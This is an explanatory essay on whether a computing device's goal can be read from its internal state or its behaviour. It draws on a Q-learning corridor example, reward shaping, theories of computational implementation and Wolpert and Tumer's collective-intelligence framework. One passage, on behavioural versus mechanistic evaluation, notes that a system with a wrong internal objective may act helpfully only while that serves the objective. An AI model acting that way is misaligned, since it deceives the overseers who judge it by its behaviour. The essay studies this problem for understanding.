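# Attributing a Goal to a Computing Device: Internal State, Observed Behaviour and the Teleological Problem

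## What it means to say that a program has a goal

An engineer has to report what an undocumented program that controls the lifts in an office building is trying to maximise. She can stop it, copy its memory and go through the variables one at a time. She can also leave it running and log which calls it answers, in what order, and how long people wait. Both methods will give her plenty of information, but quite possibly neither will answer the question.

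The teleological problem is to identify, from the internal state of a computing device, the one utility function that the device is trying to maximise. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"), is explanation by purpose, as when someone says that a lift goes down at eight o'clock to meet the morning crowd. A fork's purpose comes from its users, but some purposes supposedly belong to the thing itself, as Aristotle thought an acorn's end was to become an oak. Wolpert and Tumer gave the problem its present form in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), while working out how to design large collections of learning programs.

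Here, a device is any physical system that computes, whether or not it has goals. Its internal state consists of the values of all its variables at a given time, including the parameters that change as it learns.

### Utility function, reward, policy, learner

A utility function scores possible histories or outcomes, with higher scores for better ones. One utility function for the lifts takes the record of a whole day and returns minus the number of seconds that passengers spent waiting. Another returns minus the electricity bill. We can define as many utility functions as we like, whether or not anyone or anything pursues them. A candidate goal is a utility function proposed as a hypothesis about what a device pursues.

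A learning program receives a number called a reward at each step, and its designers intend it to learn what to do from these rewards. For the lifts, the reward could be minus one every second for each person waiting. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the reward function as something the user defines to encourage the behaviour they want. Rewards and utility functions are easy to confuse because the usual way to get a utility function over histories is to add up the rewards. But the sum can give different steps different weights. Suppose one history has rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and another has 3, 0 and 0. The plain totals are 5 and 3. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the totals are 2 and 3, so the second history ranks higher. An engineer who has found the reward in memory therefore still has to work out how the program weighs present rewards against future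 ones.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's well-known reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) attempts to establish when this is true. Even where it is true, the engineer may be unable to tell which reward signal, if any, her program is maximising, because the hypothesis concerns the form that goals can take.

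A policy is the complete rule by which a device's outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. A lift's policy can be as short as "Keep moving in the same direction while there are calls ahead, then reverse." Barto, in an article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a narrower definition, common in the field, in which a policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The program adjusts this function with experience to gain more reward. Under either definition, a policy covers every input the device could receive, including inputs it never will, so the engineer's log contains only a sample of it.

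A learner is a device whose behaviour improves with experience, by some stated measure. If passengers wait 50 seconds on average in the program's first week and 30 in its tenth, the program is a learner as measured by waiting time. If it also used more electricity every week, it got worse as measured by electricity use. Calling a device a learner therefore requires choosing a measure, and the device need not be pursuing the one an observer chooses.

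### When two utility functions express one preference

The search for "the one utility function" cannot be a search for one formula. Minus the number of seconds waited and minus the square of that number are different functions, but they rank every pair of days the same way. If the program only ever chooses between outcomes that are certain, any action that maximises one function also maximises the other, so the two count as the same preference.

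Two functions that rank all certain outcomes in the same order can still rank moves differently when the outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the program has to choose between a move that will certainly delay passengers by 40 seconds and one that will delay them by either 10 or 60 seconds, with equal probability. If the score is minus the delay in seconds, the certain delay scores −40 and the gamble averages −35, so the gamble is better. If the score is minus the square of the delay, the certain delay scores −1,600 and the gamble averages −1,850, so the certain delay is better.

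Once options include lotteries of this kind, a function *u* can be changed without altering the preference it represents only by replacing it with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any constant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, somebody choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. Both sets of scores represent the same preference because both place Bangkok three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the preference over lotteries determines only that proportion.

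The kind of sameness that applies depends on the setting. Wolpert and Tumer rank complete, fixed histories, so for them any two functions that give the same order are interchangeable. In both settings, "one utility function" means a family of equivalent functions, and it doesn't matter which member is used. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), note that most economists would say there is no fact about which member is the right one. The engineer has a problem when the functions are not equivalent, as with waiting time and electricity, and she cannot tell which one the program is pursuing.

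### The internal account and the behaviourist account

There are two broad views of what it means for a program to have a goal. According to the internal account, something represented or computed inside a device fixes its goal. In a program that controls lifts, this could be a subroutine that adds up waiting times and that the rest of the program consults before each move, or a pattern spread across thousands of numbers that no programmer ever labelled. The behaviourist account defines goals by how well a device's behaviour scores on a utility function, whatever goes on inside. If hardly any other way of running the lifts would have produced shorter waits, then on this account short waits are the program's goal.

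The internal and behaviourist accounts disagree about what would make the engineer's final report true. Neither is tied to one of her two methods, reading the memory and keeping a log. Dietrich and List distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories concern how people lived. In the same way, an engineer who accepts the internal account can use her log as evidence about the program's internal state. One who accepts the behaviourist account may well read the code, because that is the quickest way to learn what the lifts would do in a fire drill.

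The same dispute about human beings is much older. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition take a preference to be only a pattern in the choices someone makes or would make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains those choices. Okasha, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), draws the contrast in terms of utilities, which are psychologically real on one interpretation and merely represent an agent's preferences on the other. Dietrich and List defend the realist side, but hold that preferences belong to psychology and that one should not expect to replace them with descriptions of brain processes. Likewise, an internal account of a program's goal need not locate the goal at a single memory address. Thoma, in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021),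 argues for the behavioural interpretation, even for people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. The dispute is therefore unresolved even for humans, who can answer questions about their reasons.

The word "behaviourist" has associations from psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry separates a rule about method (psychologists should study behaviour and leave mental states alone), an explanatory programme (stimuli and learning history account for what animals do) and a thesis about meaning (to ascribe a mental state is to describe a tendency to behave). The behaviourist account of goals is closest to the thesis about meaning, but it is much narrower. It applies only to goals, and does not cover pain, belief or how the behaviour came about.

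A behaviourist account of goals does not have to deny that inner states exist. Even B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist in psychology, wrote that the objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to the kind of analysis he practised. Wolpert and Tumer allow that a program may well store a utility function among its variables, but they aim to prove theorems that do not depend on anyone finding it. The behaviourist usage also appears in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, applies the word "want" to such agents "in a purely behaviorist sense", meaning that they act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This definition does not address whether it feels like anything to be such an agent.

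In research on AI systems, the two accounts have become two research methods, which Rajcic and Søgaard call behavioural and mechanistic in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). Researchers either estimate from observed behaviour how far a system pursues a goal, or look for the goal in the system's internal states. The choice has practical consequences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good objectives as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong internal objective may behave helpfully for as long as that serves the objective. A behaviourist can share this worry but would describe it without referring to internal objectives, as a policy that scores well in the situations people have watched and would score badly in others.

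### What "cannot be identified" might mean

Suppose the engineer tries everything she can think of and reports that she cannot identify the program's goal. Her report is ambiguous.

She might mean that the program has one goal and she has failed to find it, which we can call a hidden goal. Dietrich and List discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When only the medium and small apples are left to choose from, the guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices. A rule of politeness would fit them, as would a complicated preference about apples in company or a wish for the host's approval. We cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Dietrich and List nonetheless hold that one can be correct and the others wrong,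 and that wider evidence, such as the guest's own account or choices in new situations, could show which.

Or she might mean that the goals are tied, with several candidates fitting equally well. Unlike in the case of the dinner guest, no further fact would decide between them. The choice of scale for a utility function is a harmless example. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more troublesome one, which is how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may be trying to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within so many minutes, and one can keep adding conditions indefinitely. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts it well in its own context. One could resist that conclusion for tennis players, who sometimes know whether they care about the margin. It is harder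 to say what in a lift program would correspond to that knowledge.

Finally, she might mean that there is no goal. She might be making this claim only about the particular device. Dietrich and List point out that the best explanation of behaviour need not involve maximising a single function; Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, on which people settle for an option that is good enough, is a serious rival. A program might equally follow a handful of rules and maximise nothing. Or she might be making the claim about machines in general. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) includes the objection that it may be useful to talk as if AI systems were intentional agents, when in reality they are just mechanisms. Someone who raises this objection can accept that such talk helps with prediction, which is how Daniel Dennett uses it in his "intentional stance", and still hold that the systems have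 no goals.

It matters which of these she means, because they call for different next steps. If the goal is hidden, she has reason to keep looking. If several goals are tied, more looking won't help, and she would do better to choose a description that suits the report's purpose. If there is no goal, someone should tell her manager that the question wrongly assumed one. Her notes may look the same in all three cases, with pages of variables and a long log but no answer.

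The two accounts also differ on particular cases. Suppose two candidate goals agree about every response in the device's policy. A behaviourist can never choose between them, because no other behaviour remains that could separate them, but someone who accepts the internal account can still hope to find exactly one of them represented inside the device. Or suppose the engineer's program is only the one-line rule about moving in the same direction and then reversing. It computes no waiting times and compares no outcomes, so on the internal account there is a good case that it has no goal. On the behaviourist account it has a goal if it scores well on some utility function, and it may well score highly on several that are not equivalent.

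## A small reward-learning program read from the inside

The lift program came without documentation, so the engineer's difficulty might come only from not knowing what its variables do. We can see how much difficulty remains once that is known by examining a program small enough to understand completely.

The program moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It starts in cell 0 and goes left or right at each step. If it goes left from cell 0, it hits the wall and stays in cell 0. Entering cell 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth.

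The program learns by Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps a table with one number for each move in each cell. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the program makes that move now and the best available moves afterwards. After every step the program corrects the entry for the move it has just made, by a rule that Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives as:

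Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the cell, *a* the move, *r* the reward that followed, *s′* the new cell and γ the discount. The "max" is the largest table entry for the new cell. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the move's value estimated from the latest step and its value in the table. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap each correction closes.

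Suppose the table starts with zeros and α is 0.5. When the program first steps from cell 1 into cell 2, the error is 1 and the entry for that move rises to 0.5. On the next run, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns no reward, but the best entry for cell 1 is now 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the entry for going right from cell 0 rises to 0.225. If the program keeps trying every move, the table eventually settles. At cell 1, right is worth 1 and left 0.81. At cell 0, right is worth 0.9 and left 0.81. Both left moves are worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because they leave the program in cell 0, where the best move is worth 0.9. A program that chooses the move with the larger entry in each cell goes right twice and reaches cell 2.

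### Which variable is the utility function?

Wolpert and Tumer call a utility function a "private utility" if a device's own variables represent it, and they put "the" in quotation marks when they write of identifying "the" private utility. The quotation marks suit the corridor program, because at least five of its variables could arguably be identified as its private utility.

The designer wrote the reward input, *r*, to express what the program should achieve, and all the learning depends on it, so it is the obvious candidate for the program's goal. Whether *r* belongs to the program or to the corridor depends on where one draws the device's boundary. But *r* covers only a single step. A program that maximised *r* one step at a time would not favour going right from cell 0, since both moves there give no reward. And *r* plays no direct part in any choice, because it arrives only after the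 move.

Another candidate is the running return, the discounted total of the rewards in a run so far. This does at least score a history. It includes steps the program can no longer affect, but Wolpert and Tumer point out that this is harmless, because a sum that starts at the beginning and a sum that starts now rank any two futures with a shared past in the same way. But Q-learning never reads the total. A programmer might keep one to plot a graph, and the program would learn exactly the same way if that line of code were deleted.

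The value table should not be treated as the program's utility function, even though the program reads it every time it moves. A utility function ought to allow for the device being wrong about which move maximises it. The program always picks the largest entry in the table, so if the table were the utility function, the program would maximise it perfectly on the first day, when every entry is zero, and could never make a mistake or have anything to learn.

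One could describe the program as trying to predict its rewards accurately, with the walk to cell 2 as a by-product, but this explains its choice of moves poorly. The description fits the update rule well, because every update shrinks the prediction error on the entry it touches. Once the table has settled, however, the error is zero for every move, left or right, so a program that only minimised errors would have no reason to walk to cell 2.

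Many versions of Q-learning also add an exploration bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 divided by the number of tries. If the table has settled and the program has gone right from cell 1 ten times and left once, right scores 1.05 and left scores 1.31, so it goes left. For some stretches of training, "try whatever is unfamiliar" may predict the program's moves better than any goal involving cell 2. Designers intend the bonus only as a means to finding rewards, and it fades as the number of tries grows, but that purpose is part of their plans and not of the code, where the bonus is simply added to each move's score.

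Most people who know the method would choose none of the five and would say instead that the program maximises discounted future reward. That seems right to me as the standard gloss on what the designers intended, but no variable holds that quantity. The table holds only estimates of it, which are poor early in training.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Someone who accepts the internal account could answer that the missing variable does not matter, because the rewards and the discount are both in memory and together define the sum. How much can we tell from the stored rewards about what the program will learn to do?

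Programmers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called shaping, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not punished for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The 1999 paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, shows how to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The programmer gives every cell a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s′*.

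Let the potentials of cells 0, 1 and 2 be 0, −5 and 0.

| Move | Original reward | Settled value | Altered reward | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0, left (wall) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Cell 0, right | 0 | 0.9 | −4.5 | 0.9 |
| Cell 1, left | 0 | 0.81 | 5 | 5.81 |
| Cell 1, right (exit) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Moving right is still the better move in both cells, but an engineer who found only the altered rewards would probably conclude that the designer wanted to keep the program away from the exit. The first step towards it gives a reward of −4.5, and the step back gives 5. The preference for moving right survives because the potential has raised both values in cell 1 by 5, and the program only compares moves within a cell. Moving back and forth to collect the 5s is also worse than leaving. Starting from cell 1, the discounted rewards are 5, −4.05, 4.05 and so on, for a total of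 5, while leaving at once gives 6.

In a short proof, Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal values and gets the same equation with the altered reward in place of the original. He also notes that one can use the optimal values themselves as potentials. In the corridor these are 0.9, 1 and 0. Both steps to the right then give a reward of 0, including the one into cell 2, while bumping into the wall gives −0.09 and retreating from cell 1 gives −0.19. The altered reward penalises delay instead of rewarding arrival, but the best policy is the same.

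Wiewiora proved that the match can hold throughout learning. Suppose one program has the altered rewards and a table of zeros, and another has the original rewards and a table that starts at −5 for both moves in cell 1. On the step from cell 0 to cell 1, the first program computes an error of −4.5 + 0 − 0 and the second an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0, which is also −4.5. On the step into cell 2, both errors are 6. Given the same experiences, the two programs always make identical corrections. They also choose moves with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between a cell's entries, as they do under almost all the usual rules. One can therefore move a number from the reward variable to the starting table without changing the program's behaviour.

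This is less damaging to the internal account than it looks. The alteration adds the same constant to the total of every complete run from a given cell, 5 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 0. By the standard for lotteries in the previous section, the original and altered totals therefore represent the same preference. Shaping refutes the claim that the goal can be read directly from the reward variable, but not the claim that the goal is the discounted total.

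Some other alterations preserve the optimal policy but change how other runs are ranked. Suppose the designer keeps the original rewards but subtracts 10 whenever the program bumps into the wall. Going right twice is still optimal. Now compare a run that bumps once and then leaves with a longer one that reaches cell 1, retreats and comes back before leaving. Under the original rewards, the first scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.729. With the penalty, it scores −9.19 and the second still scores 0.729, so the two utility functions are not equivalent even though they share an optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that only their recipe is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies, but the course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that this result assumes a complete range of possible transitions. In one particular corridor, more alterations preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance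 in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of alterations that preserve optimal policies.

### What makes a stored number a reward

The same course notes trace an earlier version of the shaping result to Porteus in 1975 and state it in terms of costs. Minimising costs takes the same arithmetic as maximising rewards, with the signs reversed, which raises the question of whether the bits alone can show which of the two a program is doing.

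Suppose the chip stores each reward and table entry as a size plus a sign bit. If we read a sign bit of 0 as "plus", entering cell 2 has a reward of 1, and the comparison circuit picks the larger of two entries. If we read it as "minus", entering cell 2 has a cost of −1, and the same circuit, doing the same thing, picks the smaller entry. The additions are correct on both readings, because reversing the sign of every number in a sum reverses the sign of the total. The same chip is therefore both a reward-maximiser and a cost-minimiser.

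The two readings are equivalent, since minimising a cost of −1 is the same preference as maximising a reward of 1, but mixing them gives the wrong goal. Someone who reads the stored number as +1 and treats it as a cost will report that the program is trying to stay out of cell 2. That report is consistent with the bits in the reward variable but not with the rest of the circuit.

Wolpert and Tumer describe an ambiguity that the rest of the circuit may not resolve. Suppose a variable *g* holds the number of the cell that gives the reward, currently 2. We could say that these bits encode the program's utility function, "reach cell 2", so that overwriting them with a 0 gives it a new goal. Or we could treat them as parameters of a single fixed utility function, "reach the cell whose number is in *g*", so that overwriting them only moves the target. Wolpert and Tumer allow either description,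 and a third in which the program has a different private utility at each moment. The first two would predict different behaviour if the corridor had a switch that rewrote *g*. A program with the fixed goal would have a reason to use the switch, and Q-learning would learn to use it if rewards then came sooner. The corridor has no such switch, so the descriptions predict the same steps.

*On two different kinds of computational indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity about what a system's abstract states mean, as with the sign bit, from ambiguity about how to group its physical states into abstract ones. The second kind has led some philosophers to a much more radical conclusion.

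### The rock, the wall and the word processor

Searle wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the textbook definition of computation, it was enough that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same formal structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, which is a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them.

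Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute stages. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so the stages are all distinct. To map a machine that alternates between states A and B onto the rock, we let A stand for "the rock is in stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B for "the rock is in stage 2, 4 or 6". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can map a successful run of the corridor program in the same way, by calling one stage "cell 0", the next "cell 1, reward 0" and the next "cell 2, reward 1". We could equally have written −4.5 and 6 for the rewards, or reversed their signs. If such mappings count, the rock has every goal we choose to assign to it.

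Chalmers replies that the mapping must respect causes and counterfactuals. B would have to follow A however the system came to be in A, not just on this occasion, and the same must hold for every transition in the machine's rules, including those that never came up. A slight change in the weather might have put the rock in a different state, and nothing in the rock corresponds to what the corridor program would have done after a wrong turn.

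He then shows that this requirement alone is too weak. If a device with the right input–output behaviour is given a complete record of its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, it satisfies all the counterfactuals for *every* finite automaton with that behaviour. A machine that always prints 0 would count as testing numbers for primality and then printing 0 whatever the result. This is uncomfortable for the teleological problem, because a corridor program that logged its inputs would count as having many different inner reward variables, provided they didn't affect its behaviour.

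Chalmers therefore requires the states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the device, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. Contrived mappings are still possible in principle, but the devices that satisfy them grow very quickly. One with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

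With this addition, the reply is convincing in the corridor example. In the program with the original rewards, the reward variable holds 0 both on the step from cell 0 to cell 1 and on the step back. In the altered program, it would have to hold −4.5 and 5 on those steps. No fixed translation of that variable alone can turn 0 into both numbers, so we can say as a matter of fact which rewards the device stores.

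Searle grants that a stricter definition, one that mentions causal relations among program states, could probably rule out walls that run WordStar. He thinks the deeper problem survives, because physical states count as computational only relative to somebody's interpretation. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, attacks the reply on different grounds. That dispute is about minds, and Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about whether disconnecting a currently idle part of a system could remove its conscious experience. That is hard to believe, but it is much easier to believe that idle parts matter to goals. A toy that rolls two cells to the right makes the same journey as a program that would have turned round if pushed the wrong way, but only the program looks like a candidate for having a goal.

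Chalmers's reply does not single out one utility function. He writes that most systems implement several automata and that which description we use may depend on our purposes, though whether each is accurate is an objective matter. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* argues that theories of this kind still permit a single physical system to implement different complex automata at the same time. A simpler reason seems to be that, in the corridor, we knew from the start exactly which program was running and still had five candidates for its utility function. An engineer can use a theory of implementation to determine which program she has, but the theory was not designed to identify which of the program's variables is its goal.

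### After the reward variable has gone

Programmers often stop training once a program performs well enough. Suppose ours then deletes the reward variable and the update rule but keeps the table. Some of the goal is still recoverable. If we take each entry and subtract 0.9 times the best entry for the next cell, we get back the original rewards, 1 for the exit and 0 for everything else. This works only if the table had settled and we know the discount. Someone who guessed a discount of 0.5 would recover rewards of 0.4 for going right from cell 0, 0.36 for either move to the left and 1 for the exit, and those fit the table just as well.

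Now suppose she deletes the table too and leaves two lines: in cell 0, go right; in cell 1, go right. The original rewards lead to these two lines, and so do the rewards that punish the first step, the fines for dawdling, and the fine of 10 for hitting the wall. A person who had never heard of rewards could have typed the same lines by hand. Working back from a policy to the rewards behind it is a research problem, but no method can tell these histories apart by examining the chip, because they all leave the same two lines in it.

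*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says that an agent has a goal in the mechanistic sense if we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. The program in training meets this criterion fairly well, since the rewards and discount serve as the goal and the updates and comparisons as the process. The two lines left after the deletion do not meet it, so the program apparently lost its goal when the programmer deleted the rest, even though its behaviour in this corridor stayed exactly the same.

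A defender of the internal account might accept that, because the deletion did change something. If the prize moved to cell 0, the learner would in time follow it and the two lines would not. The defender could instead say that the two lines get their goal from their training. But then two chips could match bit for bit and have different goals, so internal state would no longer determine a goal.

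### The argument against "goal-directed learner"

These ambiguities support an argument against a very ordinary description, that the program in the corridor is a goal-directed learner.

The first premise is that a device is a goal-directed learner only if it is trying to maximise a single utility function (or a single family of equivalent functions) and experience improves its behaviour as measured by that function.

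Premise 2: The same experience can improve a device's behaviour by one utility function and worsen it by another.

Premise 3: Nothing in the device's internal state picks out one of these functions as the one it is trying to maximise.

Premise 4: If nothing in its internal state picks out such a function, nothing does.

Conclusion: The device is not a goal-directed learner. It only gets better by some measures and worse by others.

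Premise 2 is hard to deny. Suppose the program wanders between cells 0 and 1 on its first run and takes 20 steps to get out, and on its fiftieth run takes 2. It has improved if the measure is "finish fast" but worsened if the measure is "keep moving", since it now makes 2 moves instead of 20. We cannot defend the description by saying that the program is obviously learning *something*, because any change in behaviour is an improvement by some measure, even a change caused by failing memory chips.

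Premise 4 is the strictest form of the internal account, and a behaviourist will reject it. Anyone who holds the internal account has to dispute premise 3 instead. In the corridor example, we already have all the facts about the inside of the device, so if they don't pick out one utility function, no internal facts do. This is a better argument for premise 3 than saying that the engineer looked for a goal and found none, since goals can be hidden.

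### Changing a variable and watching what follows

The best case against premise 3 is experimental. Reading the program's variables may not settle the question, but we can also change them and see what the program does.

Overwriting the running total with any number does not change the program's behaviour. Changing the reward for entering cell 2 from 1 to −1 makes the program stay out of cell 2 after some more training. If it receives a reward of 1 for every bump into the wall, it learns to stand in cell 0 and keep bumping, which is worth 10 in discounted reward. If it receives 1 for every change of cell, it moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 indefinitely. This last experiment answers the puzzle about the 20 steps. "Finish fast" and "keep moving" are not equally good descriptions of the program's goal, because the program gets better at moving when movement is rewarded and worse at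 it when only the exit is.

Changing the table also changes the program's behaviour, but only temporarily. If the settled table's entry for going left from cell 1 is raised to 2, the learning rate is 0.5, and the program always chooses the move with the larger entry, then starting from cell 0 it turns back at cell 1 eight times. By then its updates have brought the entry below 1, and it leaves by the exit as usual. A change to the reward lasts, and this difference is a good reason to treat the table as something like the program's opinion and the reward as closer to its goal.

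The discount also affects what the program should do. If each bump into the wall earns a reward of 0.05 and the exit earns 1, the program should leave with a discount of 0.9. With a discount of 0.99 it should stay at the wall forever, since the bumps are then worth 5 in total. The experiments therefore identify the rewards and the discount together, which means they identify the discounted total that no variable holds. They do so only up to the harmless differences that shaping introduces, but that is enough for the internal account, and premise 3 looks false for the program in training.

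The claim seems true again for the two lines. There is no reward left to change. We can edit a line and see the behaviour change, but that would happen whatever purpose the lines served, even if they served none.

Larger programs are harder to interpret because they usually replace the table with a neural network, in which no single number has an obvious function. Researchers can train small classifiers called probes to read information out of such a network, or they can run the experiments above on groups of its numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) turns the experimental approach into a formal theory, in which an algorithm correctly describes a network if their parts can be matched so that both have the same counterfactual behaviour. One of its examples is a network trained on a simple equality task. Looking at the weights doesn't reveal whether the network implements a given algorithm,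 but researchers can learn a translation under which it does.

The result then depends on which translations are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, translations of unlimited power can map any neural network to any algorithm. This is the problem of Putnam's rock again, and here experiments alone don't solve it. Most researchers allow only linear translations, because they hypothesise that networks encode features linearly. If that hypothesis is right, the experiments are evidence of what the network computes. But a researcher who finds a "waiting time" variable in a lift controller this way is relying on the hypothesis as well as on what she saw when she changed the variable.

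Even in the corridor, a variable can affect behaviour without being the program's goal. Moving the wall or setting the learning rate to zero changes what the program does, but nobody would call the wall's position or the learning rate its goal. The reward is different because the program comes to do more of whatever is rewarded. An observer can check for this without knowing where the reward is stored in memory, but she needs a way to score outcomes and to compare the program's score with what it would have got by behaving differently.

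## A collective of learning programs scored from outside

Wolpert and Tumer worked out such a score to solve a design problem involving many programs. Suppose the office building has six lifts, each run by a separate learning program, and nothing coordinates them. If each program earns reward for the passengers its own lift carries, all six lifts may go to the busiest floor while people wait everywhere else. The building's owner wants short waits across the whole building over the whole day. The problem is to choose a reward for each program so that the six programs produce short waits while each learns to collect more of its own reward.

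Wolpert and Tumer call a system of this kind a collective intelligence. It consists of a large set of interacting computing processes with little or no central communication or control, together with a world utility, a function that rates the possible histories of the whole system. Their examples include communication satellites, power grids, chemical plants and data networks. The world utility comes from outside the system. Nothing in a national economy represents a quantity that the whole economy is maximising, but an analyst can choose a quantity, such as average GDP over time, and rate the economy by it.

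Economists and physicists usually start from the rules that the parts of a system follow and work out what the whole will do. A designer starts from what the whole should do and has to find rules for the parts. Rules that look sensible can fail badly. In Braess's paradox, for example, opening a new road can lengthen everybody's journey because each driver takes their own quickest route.

### Theorems that do not mention the algorithm

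An engineer could try to solve the design problem by modelling the lifts in detail, with adjustable parameters for each program's reward and learning rule. She would work out how those parameters determine what the lifts do, then search for the values with the highest expected world utility. Wolpert and Tumer think this is usually impractical for the systems they have in mind, where many complicated learning programs run at the same time, the environment changes and parts break. A model that is slightly wrong about the breakdowns can lead to very bad parameter choices. Even much simpler models are hard to solve, and it is often impossible to work backwards from the desired result to the parameters.

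They had another reason, which would apply even if the modelling worked. They expected broad ranges of designs to do well regardless of the learning algorithms' details, and they wanted to be able to swap algorithms without redoing the analysis. An engineer who has modelled six lifts that use Q-learning may have to start again when somebody upgrades one of them.

So they looked for properties of a system's whole history that they expected to accompany high world utility, and proved theorems about how those properties relate. But with this approach they usually cannot prove that a particular change to a running system will help. They have to assume that a system with these properties will do better, and test that assumption in experiments.

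They are behaviourists about goals because a theorem that covers every learning algorithm cannot refer to the variables of any particular one, including those that hold its goal. This reason is practical, so someone could accept it and still believe that every learning program has a definite goal somewhere in memory.

### Private and personal utilities

In the formal framework, each program is a node. A node's state at a given time includes its outputs, its observations and all its internal parameters. The system is deterministic, so the state of all the nodes at one time fixes everything that happens later. Apparent randomness comes from an extra node, the environment, which nobody observes directly. When Wolpert and Tumer write informally that a program "chooses" something, they are comparing one complete history of the system with another.

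A node may have a private utility, stored in its own variables, for example as a subroutine that its program calls to evaluate a history. A personal utility is a function that an outside analyst assigns to the node to rate its performance, and no variable in the system has to represent it. If a lift's private utility is the number of passengers it carries, an analyst can still use the building's total waiting time or electricity bill as its personal utility. She can do the same for a lift that has no private utility.

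Wolpert and Tumer introduce the teleological problem as their reason for keeping personal and private utilities separate. They say their approach will be purely behaviourist insofar as their theorems mention only personal utilities, "without any need to interpret what a computational device is 'trying to do'". They still often use private utilities in their informal explanations.

The personal utilities an analyst chooses need not be discounted sums of rewards, and they may even change with time. Wolpert and Tumer remark that a learner whose goal keeps changing inconsistently will become "confused", but its designers may not mind, because the confusion could improve the whole system's performance. The world utility must stay the same, because designers who cannot rank complete histories do not have a well-defined task.

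### The intelligence score

The raw value of a given utility function *U* is a poor measure of how well one lift did today. It depends on the units, so equivalent functions give different values for the same day. It is also affected by events the lift could not control. If the power failed at ten o'clock, the value will be low even if no program could have done better.

Game theorists have the same difficulty when they try to measure the performance of players who are less than perfectly rational. They often model the player as a very simple machine and assume that it plays perfectly within the machine's limits. Wolpert and Tumer object that this reintroduces a model of the learner, usually an unrealistic one, and that the results are likely to depend on the choice of model.

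Their own measure compares what the node did with what it could have done in the same circumstances. We pick a moment and call it time 0. We keep the past as it was, and we keep the state of every other node at time 0 as it was. Then we replace this node's state with an alternative, let the system's laws run forward, and evaluate *U* on the history that results. After repeating this for every alternative, we report the fraction of them that did no better than the actual state. In slightly simplified notation, the score is:

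ε = ∫ Θ[ U(h) − U(p, C(s′, o)) ] dμ(s′)

Here *h* is the actual history, *p* is the past, *o* is the state of all the other nodes at time 0, and *s′* is an alternative state for this node. C(s′, o) is the future that the system's laws produce from *s′* and *o*. Θ equals 1 if the bracket is positive or zero and 0 if it is negative, so only the alternatives that do no better are counted. The measure μ assigns each alternative a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If there are finitely many options with equal weights, the score is the fraction of options, including the one taken, that are no better than the one taken.

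The other nodes can react after time 0. If our lift had gone up instead of down, the other five might have gone somewhere else a minute later, and the alternative history includes those reactions.

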